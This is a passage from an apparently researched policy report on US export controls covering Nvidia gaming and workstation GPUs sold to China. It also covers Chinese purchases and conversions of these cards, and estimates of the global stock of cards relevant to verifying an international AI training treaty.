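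There is also a lower category for less dense chips. Export Compliance Daily gives its limits as a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 to 5.92.

The RTX 4090D and RTX 5090D have densities of about 7.7 and 6.3, which would normally put both in the strict category. They stay out of it because the rule exempts any chip, whatever its density, that has a TPP under 4,800 and that its maker hasn't "designed or marketed" for data centres.

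This exemption treats nearly identical products differently. Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia's L4, a data-centre card, and its RTX 4070 Ti gaming card both have a TPP of 1,936, but only the L4 needs a licence for China. The L40, a data-centre card that uses the RTX 4090's chip, is also controlled, even though its TPP of about 2,900 is well below that of the uncontrolled RTX 4090D.

Gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more are controlled, but a new licence exception, Notified Advanced Computing, covers them, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). The exporter must notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping to China, and BIS can refuse. Data-centre chips in the lower category can use the same exception. Tom's Hardware therefore overstated the law when it concluded that Nvidia could no longer ship the RTX 4090 to China. In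 practice, though, Nvidia replaced the card there with the RTX 4090D, which needs no notice.

| Card | TPP | Performance density | Position for export to China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | licence, or exception with notice |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 7.7 | not controlled |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 8.9 | licence, or exception with notice |
| RTX 5090D | 4,750 | 6.3 | not controlled |
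| RTX 5090D V2 | 4,750 | 6.3 | not controlled |
| RTX PRO 6000, workstation edition | 8,061 | 10.7 | licence, or exception with notice |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | licence |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | licence |

Nvidia also sells a server edition of the RTX PRO 6000, which can't use the exception because it is a data-centre product.

In April 2024 BIS added a second exception, which requires no notice and covers, among other things, transfers of eligible cards within China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). Both exceptions normally require a written purchase order. BIS is notified when an exporter first sends an RTX 4090 to China under the notified exception, but not when its owner resells it there. An inspector would need Chinese records to find out where the card is now.

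The "designed or marketed" test depends on what the maker does, so a buyer can fill a data centre with RTX 5090Ds without changing the card's status. A separate control partly covers this case by requiring a licence from an exporter who knows that a product, even an uncontrolled one, is going into a Chinese supercomputer. The definition of a supercomputer includes a system that reaches 200,000 teraFLOP per second at 32 bits within 41,600 cubic feet. About 1,900 RTX 5090Ds would reach that speed. But the control depends on what the exporter knows, and a wholesaler supplying shops may never learn who ends up with the cards.

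### Why the RTX 5090D is still fast in games

The RTX 4090D has fewer working units than the RTX 4090, so it is somewhat slower at everything. Nvidia put the loss in 4K games at about 5%.

The RTX 5090D has the same general arithmetic units, 32 gigabytes of memory and memory bandwidth as the RTX 5090. Nvidia reduced only the peak speed of the tensor cores, by 29%. This hardly changes the frame rate in games, which do most of their drawing on the general units and the ray-tracing circuits. Games use the tensor cores mainly to sharpen low-resolution frames and generate extra ones, which takes a small part of the time.

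The cut may not slow training much either. The RTX 5090 would score only 3,352 with 32-bit accumulation, so Nvidia didn't have to slow that mode to get under 4,800. If Nvidia left it unchanged, the RTX 5090D trains at 16 bits as fast as the RTX 5090. If Nvidia slowed every mode by 29%, the card peaks at about 148 teraFLOP per second in that mode, still 90% of the RTX 4090's peak. Anyone with the card could find out which by timing a large matrix multiplication. Either way, the 4-bit speed has to fall, which matters for newer low-precision methods.

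### Why the V2 lost memory

The RTX 5090D V2, from August 2025, has the same TPP as the first version but only 24 gigabytes of memory and 1,344 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. Neither figure affects TPP, so the 2023 rule can't explain the change.

The likely reason is the H20, an accelerator that Nvidia made for China. Its TPP is only about 2,400, but it reads memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, which makes it good at inference. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, along with any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or link speed. Press reports later put the new bandwidth limit at 1,400 gigabytes per second. The RTX 5090D, at 1,792, is over that limit, and the V2 is just under it. BIS hadn't published this number in its rules, so the explanation relies on the press reports and on the V2's bandwidth being just under the reported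 limit.

The smaller memory may be a side effect of reducing the bandwidth. The RTX 5090 has 16 memory chips, each with 2 gigabytes and 32 data wires, so leaving out four cuts both bandwidth and memory by a quarter.

These losses affect AI work more directly than the first version's did. For a chatbot with 14 gigabytes of weights and one user, the maximum speed falls from 128 to 96 tokens per second. By the 16-byte rule, training an 8-billion-parameter model requires the memory of six V2 cards instead of four RTX 5090Ds.

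### Case-by-case review in January 2026

In January 2026 the US government loosened its export policy on much faster chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export chips to China if they have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is within these limits, with the H100's TPP and 4,800 gigabytes per second of bandwidth, but the B200, at about 36,000 TPP, is not. Pillsbury notes that President Trump had announced the policy in December 2025 in exchange for a 25% fee to the government.

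The rule covers the H200, its equivalents and "less advanced chips", and sets no separate limits for gaming or workstation cards. The RTX 4090, the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000 all qualify under its numerical limits. The rule changes nothing for cards under 4,800 that Nvidia sells for games, because they already didn't need a licence.

However, the conditions suit large orders of accelerators much better than sales to gamers. The exporter must ship from the United States, after an independent American laboratory has tested at least a sample of each shipment. Shipments of the product to China and Macau can't exceed half of its US sales. The buyer also has to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. Companies assemble most gaming cards in Asia, so they would have to send the cards to America and back. BIS still presumes denial for re-exports from other countries.

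The change also affects why a Chinese company would buy gaming cards. A company that gets a licence for H200s has less use for RTX 5090s, at least for training, while one that can't get a licence can still use the gaming cards as a substitute.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, Chinese companies that couldn't buy the newest chips could rent them in Southeast Asian data centres, as The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) describes. BIS issued an interim rule on 16 November to limit this, and it took effect three days later.

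The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to data centres anywhere in the world that supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. An exporter who knows that controlled chips are going to such a data centre needs a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, totalled across all chips available to those companies. That is about 760 H100s or 1,790 RTX 5090s. The rule counts data centres together if their networks let them operate as one.

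The rule leaves the definition of a controlled chip unchanged, according to Greenberg Traurig. It therefore covers the RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 but not the RTX 5090D. A data centre in Malaysia with 10,000 RTX 5090Ds would have 47.5 million TPP, almost four times the threshold, but no controlled chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters can't use licence exceptions under this control unless BIS says otherwise, so the special route for gaming cards doesn't help with the RTX 5090.

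The same rule requires a licence for controlled chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports each month what it sent, how many and to whom. Taken literally, the licence requirement also covers RTX 5090s shipped to a computer shop in Bangkok. According to National Law Review, most licence exceptions no longer apply to these countries, but a few still do. If the exception for gaming cards is not one of those few, ordinary importers will face more paperwork, and their licence applications will give inspectors a record of cards that are currently traded without one.

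A Chinese company can't avoid the controls by buying through a foreign branch. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) repeats that companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent have needed a licence since November 2023, wherever they are. The controls also apply when a foreign company has put the chip on a graphics card. National Law Review notes that a controlled chip stays under US rules when it is built into a foreign-made board or server.

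### China's restrictions

The Chinese government has its own reasons to keep Nvidia's cards out, chiefly to create demand for Chinese chips. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the country's internet regulator had told its largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D. Nvidia had adapted this workstation card for China, lowering its memory bandwidth to meet the US limits. The next month the newspaper reported that customs officers had stepped up checks on Nvidia's AI chips at major ports.

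The reports show that American permission doesn't guarantee a sale, although they concerned products for AI rather than games, and an instruction to a few large companies is easier to enforce than a ban on cards in shops. If importers bring in cards against Chinese instructions, official import figures will be too low, which complicates any estimate based on trade records. The owners will also have a reason to hide the cards that is unrelated to an AI treaty.

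### Loophole or reasonable exemption

Critics call the data-centre test a loophole because it depends on how a card is labelled. The L4 and the RTX 4070 Ti do the same amount of arithmetic, and a card can be used in a server regardless of how Nvidia markets it. MEPipe provides a practical example with its cluster of RTX 4090s.

IAPS argued that the test should stay because nobody has a better technical one, and the obvious alternatives do have problems. Lowering the TPP limit for gaming cards to 2,400, where the lower data-centre category starts, would also catch the RTX 5080, which people buy to play games. Density can't separate the L4 from the RTX 4070 Ti because they use the same chip design. Link speed separates gaming cards from the A100 and H100, but not from the L4 and L40, which also lack NVLink. Memory capacity looks more promising, but workshops can add memory after the sale.

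Nvidia called the Biden administration's January 2025 proposal for worldwide licensing "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). In the same statement, it complained that the rules would cover technology already common in gaming PCs. BIS never enforced the plan and has now formally withdrawn it. Nvidia also lobbied against the remote-access rule, according to The Tech Portal.

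The argument that the thresholds are out of date has some force. The 4,800 limit once singled out the A100, the leading AI chip of its day, and a gaming card, the RTX 5090, now scores 34% higher than the A100. But the RTX 5090 has only two-thirds of the A100's training speed, so much of the apparent progress comes from how TPP treats accumulation. Measuring speed with 32-bit accumulation would fix that, but it would also put the RTX 5090 under the limit, which the critics are unlikely to want.

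The Trump administration seems content with the exemption. On the day BIS issued the remote-access rule, CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* quoted the president on chips below the controlled level: "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing."

That position is easier to defend for export controls than for a treaty. Export controls can work by making Chinese AI training slower and more expensive, even if some computing power gets through. Inspectors enforcing a treaty limit on training need to know roughly how much hardware a country has, and the RTX 5090D is exempt from the controls that would help them count it.

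## Gaming cards in Chinese AI companies and laboratories

Chinese AI companies reportedly buy gaming cards in large numbers. Where their use is reported, it is mostly inference, and there is no public evidence that a Chinese company has pretrained a large model on them. Companies' own papers and purchase records are the most reliable evidence, but they mostly describe data-center accelerators. The biggest claims about gaming cards come from unnamed sources and workshop videos.

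### High-Flyer's clusters

High-Flyer, the Hangzhou hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, spent about 200 million yuan on its first AI cluster, Fire-Flyer 1, and retired it in 2021 after roughly a year and a half. It is unclear whether the cluster contained gaming cards or accelerators, and the cost is consistent with either, so the cluster can't count as an example of training on gaming cards.

The second cluster is much better documented. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes how DeepSeek trained models on 10,000 A100s of the version that plugs into an ordinary PCIe slot. Each server had eight A100s and one 200-gigabit network card, while Nvidia's own A100 server has nine network cards. The A100s were about 83% as fast at matrix multiplication as those in Nvidia's server, but the cluster cost half as much as one built from Nvidia's servers and used 40% less energy.

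DeepSeek had to write its own software for this. The software adds up the gradients on the servers' CPUs while the cards keep calculating, which was faster on these machines than Nvidia's standard library. The same approach should suit recent gaming cards, because they have to send their data through the host computer anyway.

Fire-Flyer 2 is therefore good evidence that a company can run a very large training cluster over PCIe, but it was easier to build than a gaming-card version would be. Each A100 had 40 gigabytes of memory, and DeepSeek designed the cluster in 2021 mainly for models with fewer than a billion parameters. When the company moved to large language models, it joined pairs of cards with NVLink bridges, which recent gaming cards can't use.

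### University papers and purchases

The clearest Chinese examples of training on gaming cards are Tsinghua University's short tests of MEPipe for pretraining and RoundPipe for fine-tuning. Zhipu AI's sponsorship of MEPipe is the closest documented link between a Chinese developer of large models and such training.

No gaming card would meet the requirements in two purchasing specifications from Tsinghua University. One requires six servers with at least four cards each, and every card must have 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and a 16-bit speed of 312 teraFLOP per second, which are the A100's figures. The other requires at least two cards with the same amount and type of memory and no fans of their own. Such cards could be used for training or inference.

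*计算系统*, a guide to the AI platform at the Institute of High Energy Physics (IHEP) in Beijing, lists 32 Chinese-made accelerators, eight A800s and eight L40s, but no gaming cards. Researchers share the platform, so it probably runs several kinds of work.

C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were often hard to spot because they were part of much larger contracts. The chips were worth $1.7 million in total, or about $30,000 each, so most were probably accelerators. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips* uses more than 100 tenders and academic papers to show that buyers in China were already getting H200s through the grey market.

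These records would miss many gaming cards, though. C4ADS counted only restricted chips, which leaves out the RTX 4090D and RTX 5090D, and a laboratory may not need a public tender to buy a few cards. The records are good evidence that Chinese researchers prefer accelerators when they can get them, but they are a poor guide to how many gaming cards those researchers own.

### Start-ups and the H20

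Small companies had a financial reason to choose gaming cards. In 2024 a server with eight H20 accelerators cost about 1.3 million yuan, while one RTX 4090 cost between 16,000 and 20,000 yuan. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startups turn to GeForce gaming GPUs*, which relays a report by the Chinese site MyDrivers, the price of the server would buy 65 gaming cards.

That comparison leaves out the computers the gaming cards would need. The MEPipe paper prices a complete server with eight RTX 4090s at $30,000, or about 215,000 yuan. The money for the H20s would therefore buy six such servers, with 48 cards in total.

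Tom's Hardware also assumes that the H20 is more powerful than the RTX 4090, which is only partly true. The H20's export score of about 2,400 corresponds to roughly 150 teraFLOP per second at 16 bits, while the 4090 reaches 165 even in the slower mode that training needs. The H20 has four times the 4090's memory bandwidth, 96 gigabytes of memory and NVLink, which matter a lot for running a large model but much less for fine-tuning a small one.

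The report doesn't say what the start-ups did with their cards. One entrepreneur described moving from rented A100s and H100s to used V100s and RTX 3090s, and expected the RTX 4090 to be good enough. The entrepreneur worked on AI applications, which suggests the cards were used for inference and perhaps some fine-tuning. Another company planned to deploy 100 RTX 4090s that August. Training one model on all 100 for a year, at the speed MEPipe achieved, would have used less than 2% of the compute estimated for GPT-4.

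A second wave of buying followed the American restrictions on the H20 in April 2025. Cao (2025), in *Nvidia’s consumer graphics cards see price hikes in China*, reported that AI companies were rushing to stockpile RTX 5090 series cards as possible alternatives. The H20 was attractive mainly for inference, so its replacements probably were too, though stockpiled cards are not yet in use for either inference or training.

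### A million gaming and workstation chips

In October 2026 the Financial Times, citing several unnamed people in the industry, reported that Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation chips that year. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs* says the companies mostly bought the RTX Pro 6000D, the RTX Pro 5000 and the RTX 5090.

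Only the last of these is a gaming card, and its share is unknown. If it made up a tenth of a million cards, there would be 100,000 RTX 5090s, with the peak training speed of about 21,000 H100s. A twentieth would equal the 50,000-card cluster imagined in the first section. Any estimate of how much training the cards could support therefore depends heavily on this share.

It is also unclear which version of the RTX 5090 the buyers got. Both Tom's Hardware and UDN's *FT：陸企狂訂逾百萬顆NVIDIA遊戲與工作站晶片 補AI晶片缺口*, a Taiwanese account of the same report, describe the chips as compliant with US export controls, but the RTX 5090 exceeds the US limit. Either some of these cards were RTX 5090Ds, or buyers got the full version by other routes.

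According to UDN, the companies bought the chips because China's own supply of AI chips would reach only about 3.5 million in 2026, including a million made abroad, against demand of well over 5 million. Also, many of their engineers already knew CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and found Huawei's equivalent harder to use. The Nvidia chips were worse than Huawei's Ascend 910C at most kinds of computing, but good enough for simpler work such as prefill.

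Prefill is the first part of inference, in which the model processes the user's prompt before it starts to answer. It suits gaming cards because the card can process the whole prompt at once, so its limited memory bandwidth hardly matters. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a prompt of 4,000 tokens, prefill takes about 64 trillion FLOP, or 0.3 seconds on an RTX 5090 at its training speed, while reading the model's 16 gigabytes of weights from memory takes only 0.009 seconds.

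Memory bandwidth matters much more when a model generates its answer than when it processes the prompt, a stage called prefill. A company can therefore run prefill on cheaper gaming cards and pass the intermediate results to accelerators, which generate the answers. This frees some accelerator capacity, possibly for training. An inspector who found only prefill on a company's gaming cards would still need to check how the company was using the freed capacity.

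### Orders for the RTX Pro 5500

The largest orders in recent reports are for the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation card that Nvidia had barely begun to make at the time. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of them, at about $11,400 each. The story, as carried by the Indian Express, cites three unnamed people who said the companies wanted the cards primarily for inference.

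The RTX Pro 5500 has as many general arithmetic units as the RTX 5090 but 84 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500*. A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters fits on one RTX Pro 5500 but would need three RTX 5090s. The card is also below the American export limit.

Bloomberg later put total Chinese orders at about 6 million chips. Readers can easily mistake these orders for hardware that Chinese companies already own, so the table separates the stages. The delivery figures come from UDN's *彭博：輝達大陸客戶訂購600萬顆晶片 未來4個月估獲交付僅1%*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

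| Stage | Number of RTX Pro 5500s | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent | over 3 million | unnamed sources |
| Ordered by all Chinese customers | about 6 million | unnamed sources |
| Expected by the end of 2026 | thousands | buyers' expectations |
| Expected around February 2027 | tens of thousands | buyers' expectations |
| Expected by the end of 2027 | about 700,000 | one buyer's internal estimate |
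| Installed in early November 2026 | none | deliveries hadn't started |

Exame's *Clientes chineses esperam receber só 1% dos chips Nvidia encomendados* (2026) says that Nvidia hasn't guaranteed any of this. One Reuters source said Nvidia had told its partners to expect 5% to 10% of what they asked for. Another said the company could make at most 3 million of the cards for the whole world in 2027. Nvidia needs the same factories for its next generation of accelerators, which earn it more.

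The orders probably overstate demand, because a company that expects to receive a tenth of its order has a strong incentive to ask for more than it needs, and 6 million cards would cost nearly $70 billion. The best-documented purchase is far smaller. Tansun Technology, an AI-computing company listed in Shenzhen, disclosed on 13 October that it had agreed to buy 20,000 cards, and warned that shortages or export controls could delay or reduce the delivery.

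Chinese demand for this kind of card can also change quickly. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post reported tepid interest in the RTX Pro 6000D. Buyers at first thought it too expensive and hoped that Washington would allow a better chip. However, Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported that several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands before the Chinese regulator intervened. A year later the card was among the main chips in the Financial Times report.

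A card under the export limit can reach at most 300 teraFLOP per second at 16 bits, so if 700,000 RTX Pro 5500s arrive, their combined peak speed could be up to that of about 210,000 H100s. Their buyers want them for inference, but their memory would make them easier to train on than gaming cards.

### Conversion workshops

Most gaming cards are too wide for a standard eight-card server and run too hot when placed side by side. Conversion workshops move the graphics chip and its memory to a more compact circuit board, then fit a blower, a cooler whose fan pushes air along the card and out the back. The converted cards take up only two slots each, and some also have more memory.

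Windows Central's *Chinese GPU recycling factories have a workaround* described such a workshop in late 2023, soon after the new American rules restricted the RTX 4090. It relied on the account of one user of a Chinese forum, who visited and saw workers removing the chips and memory from RTX 4090s.

A few months later, the Financial Times found better sources, two factory managers and two chip buyers, who said workshops were stripping thousands of gaming cards every month, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese companies are repurposing chips for AI*. Their direct knowledge is reasonable evidence that the trade existed, though all four were unnamed. The same report called the cards a rough workaround and said that slow connections between them made it hard to train large models by adding more cards.

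By October 2026 the workshops had moved on to the RTX 5090. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s* describes production lines that convert brand-new cards, including Nvidia's own model. That model is already two slots wide, so buyers presumably wanted the converted card's different airflow.

The article's claim that workshops are "probably" converting thousands of RTX 5090s every day is its writer's guess, and it fits poorly with the Financial Times total of just over a million. Two thousand a day would be 730,000 a year, which would leave little room in that total for the two workstation models. The workshops could have reached that rate only recently, or their output could include cards for customers outside China. Nvidia has reportedly stopped making the RTX 5090, so the workshops may soon run out of new ones.

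The video doesn't identify the buyers either. Tom's Hardware says they are likely to be data centres or AI laboratories, which is plausible because few others need blower cards. But an eight-card server can be used for training, fine-tuning or inference, and an inspector can't tell which from the conversion. The workshops are useful to an inspector mainly because a few people handle large numbers of cards there.

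### Idle cards

In 2025 data-centre operators were removing converted RTX 4090Ds, which had 48 gigabytes of memory instead of the usual 24, and reselling them for 20,000 to 40,000 yuan each. According to TechRadar's *Data centers in China are dumping rare 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs*, which relays DigiTimes Asia, operators could make money faster by reselling the cards than by renting them out for three to five years.

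The operators needed customers to use at least 70% of their capacity to break even, but often less than 20% was in use. (These figures measure the share of capacity in use, not the share of a card's peak speed.) The cards were for rent, so their workload depended on customers, and they were idle much of the time. TechRadar adds that sellers convert the cards to blower coolers before reselling them to consumers, which seems backwards because servers need blowers.

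The sales weaken the idea that Chinese companies were desperate for any card that could train a model. If customers had wanted to pool gaming cards for large runs, operators with idle RTX 4090Ds should have been able to rent them out. However, some operators may have sold cards to make room for newer hardware, and the market had changed by late 2026, when companies couldn't get enough chips. Old records of where cards were installed may also be out of date, because a card that was in a data centre in 2024 could now be in a gaming PC.

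### Better chips for training

Chinese companies that wanted to train large models could also buy Nvidia's H20. Shilov (2025), in *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x*, relays reports that they spent over $16 billion on H20s in early 2025, led by Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The April restrictions may have interrupted some of these orders, but the total is still far larger than any spending on gaming cards reported at the time.

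China's own chips are another alternative. UDN reports that domestic production more than doubled in 2026. In July, Dawning Information Industry (Sugon) exhibited the Dawning 8000. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) calls it the first domestically produced cluster with 100,000 cards, though a trade fair exhibit doesn't prove that a cluster of that size works. Other companies are making similar plans, and DeepSeek reportedly intends to put 160,000 Huawei accelerators in a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

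Companies could also train abroad by renting the newest Nvidia accelerators in South-East Asia. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that C4ADS investigated, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and its owners may have ties to China. That would buy about 150,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, ignoring the cost of other hardware. The import records don't show who used the chips or which models they trained.

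Because Chinese companies have alternatives such as renting H100s in Malaysia, their choices are weaker evidence about whether gaming cards can train large models. Companies that use gaming cards for inference but pay heavily for accelerators may have found that gaming cards scale badly. They would also do this if training on gaming cards worked but was slower and more trouble than renting H100s. A fair test would require buyers who don't have these alternatives.

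Chinese companies may soon lose access to foreign data centres. On 3 November 2026, The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips* linked to a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told its data-centre customers to reduce their exposure to China. The American rule on remote access followed within two weeks. If foreign data centres turn Chinese companies away while the RTX Pro 5500 stays scarce, some will have a much stronger reason to try pretraining on the gaming cards they already own.

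## The world stock of gaming cards and the training it could support

Probably between 2 and 8 million RTX 3090s, 4090s and 5090s are still in use. Together they have the peak training speed of 300,000 to 1.3 million H100s. In theory, a training run the size of GPT-4's would take about 2% of the world's RTX 4090s. A run the size of Grok 4's, which at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is the largest Epoch AI knows of, would take more than half of them.

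### How many cards are there?

Nvidia doesn't publish sales by model, so any count has to start from indirect evidence. The most useful source is Valve's monthly hardware survey of people who use Steam, its online shop for PC games. In one survey after the RTX 5090's launch, 0.76% of the PCs surveyed had an RTX 4090 and 0.37% had an RTX 5090.

To convert these percentages into numbers of cards, we need the number of PCs on Steam. *Steam Breaks its Own Record* (AleksandarK) gives a confirmed figure of 132 million monthly Steam users and a newer figure, from the magazine PC Gamer, of over 220 million. If each user has one PC, there are 1.0 or 1.7 million RTX 4090s and 0.5 or 0.8 million RTX 5090s.

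The survey is voluntary, and its sample can be badly off. TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5070 is the world's most popular gaming GPU* reported that this cheaper card's share had jumped to 9.42% in February 2026, and suggested skewed sampling as the cause. By July its share was 3.62%, according to TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5070 is now the third most popular desktop gaming GPU*. Ownership presumably didn't fall by 60% in five months. An error that large in the RTX 5090's share would put the count anywhere from 300,000 to 2 million, even with the larger user figure.

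A card's share can also fall while the number in use stays the same. Digital Trends' *The RTX 4090 is more popular on Steam than any AMD GPU* reports a 0.96% share for the RTX 4090 in the earlier survey. If the number of PCs on Steam then grew by 26%, the same cards would make up 0.76%. PCs may also outnumber users, since over half of active users played on more than one device in 2025, according to gamedevreports' *Valve*. The biggest gap in Steam's data is cards in servers that never run a game, which are the ones an inspector would most want to count.

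Shipments give a rough check. Jon Peddie Research's *Global add-in board market* (2025) counts 12.0 million graphics boards of all kinds in the third quarter of 2025. The quarterly figures in Peddie (2025) and I-Connect007 add up to about 44 million for the year. Shipments held up in 2026. Peddie's *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter* counts 11.8 million in the first quarter, and *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* counts 12.5 million in the second. The 10% in the second title doesn't match these totals, but the difference is too small to matter here.

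The total between the RTX 5090's launch and June 2026 is nearly 69 million boards. For the RTX 4090's time on sale, from October 2022 to January 2025, it was roughly 70 million. The second total is less certain because the figures for all but three quarters are partly guesswork. For those three, TechPowerUp gives 8.7 and 9.5 million for the first two quarters of 2024, and the growth rates it reports imply just over 6 million for the second quarter of 2023.

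Nvidia made most of these boards, with a share of 84% in late 2024 and 94% a year later, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Now Controls Over 90% Of PC Graphics Card Market*. If 5% of Nvidia's boards were the top model, the company sold about 3.0 million RTX 4090s, and 3.2 million RTX 5090s by June 2026. That percentage is probably too high for cards this expensive, so these numbers are the high estimates below.

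Revenue figures don't rule out these estimates. The boards sold in the third quarter of 2025 were worth $8.8 billion, or $733 each on average. If one Nvidia board in twenty was an RTX 5090 sold at list price, those cards made up about an eighth of the market's value, which is possible. Nvidia's gaming revenue, including laptop chips, was about $21.8 billion over the two financial years to January 2025. Nvidia sells most of its gaming chips to companies that build the cards, so it earns less than the shop price. If it earned $1,000 per RTX 4090, 3 million of them would account for 14% of that revenue.

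Some of the older cards have also broken or are no longer used. Jon Peddie Research expects 193 million boards to be in use in 2030, with yearly sales of somewhat under 50 million, which implies that a board lasts a little over four years. Most RTX 3090s are older than that, but they probably last longer than most cards because their 24 gigabytes of memory make them popular second-hand. The high estimate assumes that Nvidia sold 3 million and that two-thirds still work.

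| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 0.5 million | 1.0 million | 2.0 million |
| RTX 4090 | 1.0 million | 2.0 million | 3.0 million |
| RTX 5090 | 0.5 million | 1.2 million | 3.2 million |
| All three | 2.0 million | 4.2 million | 8.2 million |
| H100s with the same peak training speed | 310,000 | 660,000 | 1.3 million |
| H100s with the same peak 8-bit speed | 620,000 | 1.3 million | 2.6 million |

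The low estimates multiply each card's share on Steam by 132 million users. The middle estimates use 220 million users and add a guess of 400,000 RTX 5090s, 300,000 RTX 4090s and 100,000 RTX 3090s that never run Steam. The RTX 3090's 0.4% share on Steam is also an assumption. The middle estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

### Why the H100 count doubles

The two H100 rows differ because of the accumulation limit on gaming cards. An RTX 4090 runs at a sixth of an H100's speed in ordinary 16-bit training, but at a third of the H100's 8-bit speed in the 4090's fastest 8-bit mode.

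*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) counts 100 high-end gaming cards as 33 H100s, which fits the RTX 4090's fastest mode. For ordinary 16-bit training, 100 RTX 4090s match only 17 H100s, so the choice of mode changes the estimate by about a factor of two. The study uses its figure to warn against very low treaty limits, because an inspector checking how tens of AI chips were being used would also have to check that nobody had secretly put together 100 gaming cards. The warning holds whether those cards match 33 H100s or 17.

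Epoch AI uses the 8-bit measure for accelerators, so the comparisons below with its figures use the last row of the table. This makes the gaming cards look better than they are.

### Compared with accelerators

The world's accelerators totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents by early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts the total at around 20 million in May. The middle estimate for gaming cards is about 7% of that.

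The gaming cards' share is falling quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the accelerator stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of those 20 million were added that year. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the stock would pass 50 million by the end of 2026, and the gaming cards would be under 3% of it. Jon Peddie Research expects sales of graphics boards to shrink by 2.5% a year until 2030.

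The two stocks are much closer in number of chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had shipped 7 million accelerators of its two latest generations by October 2025. The stock of top gaming cards is perhaps 4.2 million, about 60% as many, with far less computing power.

The gaming cards also use more electricity than data-center chips for the same amount of computing. All 4.2 million at full power would draw about 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's 15 million H100-equivalents draw just over 10 gigawatts, again for the chips alone, so the gaming cards would use almost a fifth as much power for less than a tenth of the speed.

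A shrinking share is reassuring if the worry is that someone will overtake the leading AI companies, but it matters less for a treaty with a fixed limit. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't rise as companies build more data centres, so the number of gaming cards needed to break it stays the same.

### Compared with smuggled chips

A government that wants secret computing power could also get it from smuggled AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power. The middle estimate for gaming cards at training speed is also 660,000, but this is a coincidence, and the measures differ.

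Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, but considers 10% to 80% plausible. The second method multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each sells. The results were 530,000 and 700,000, which are fairly close for such uncertain inputs, though part of the second method came from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) put smuggled chips at between 1% and 40% of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024.

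By Epoch AI's estimate, about 466,000 smuggled accelerators together have half the combined 8-bit speed of all the top gaming cards in the world. They are also already in one country and were built for servers. Legal sales could be larger. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* puts the cap on H200 exports under the January 2026 rule at 890,000. That many H200s would have the peak training speed of 5.3 million RTX 4090s, which is probably more than Nvidia has ever made.

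Gaming cards are a poor first choice for a cheating state that can get accelerators. They become more attractive if a treaty works, because inspectors would then have registered most accelerators.

### What a run would need

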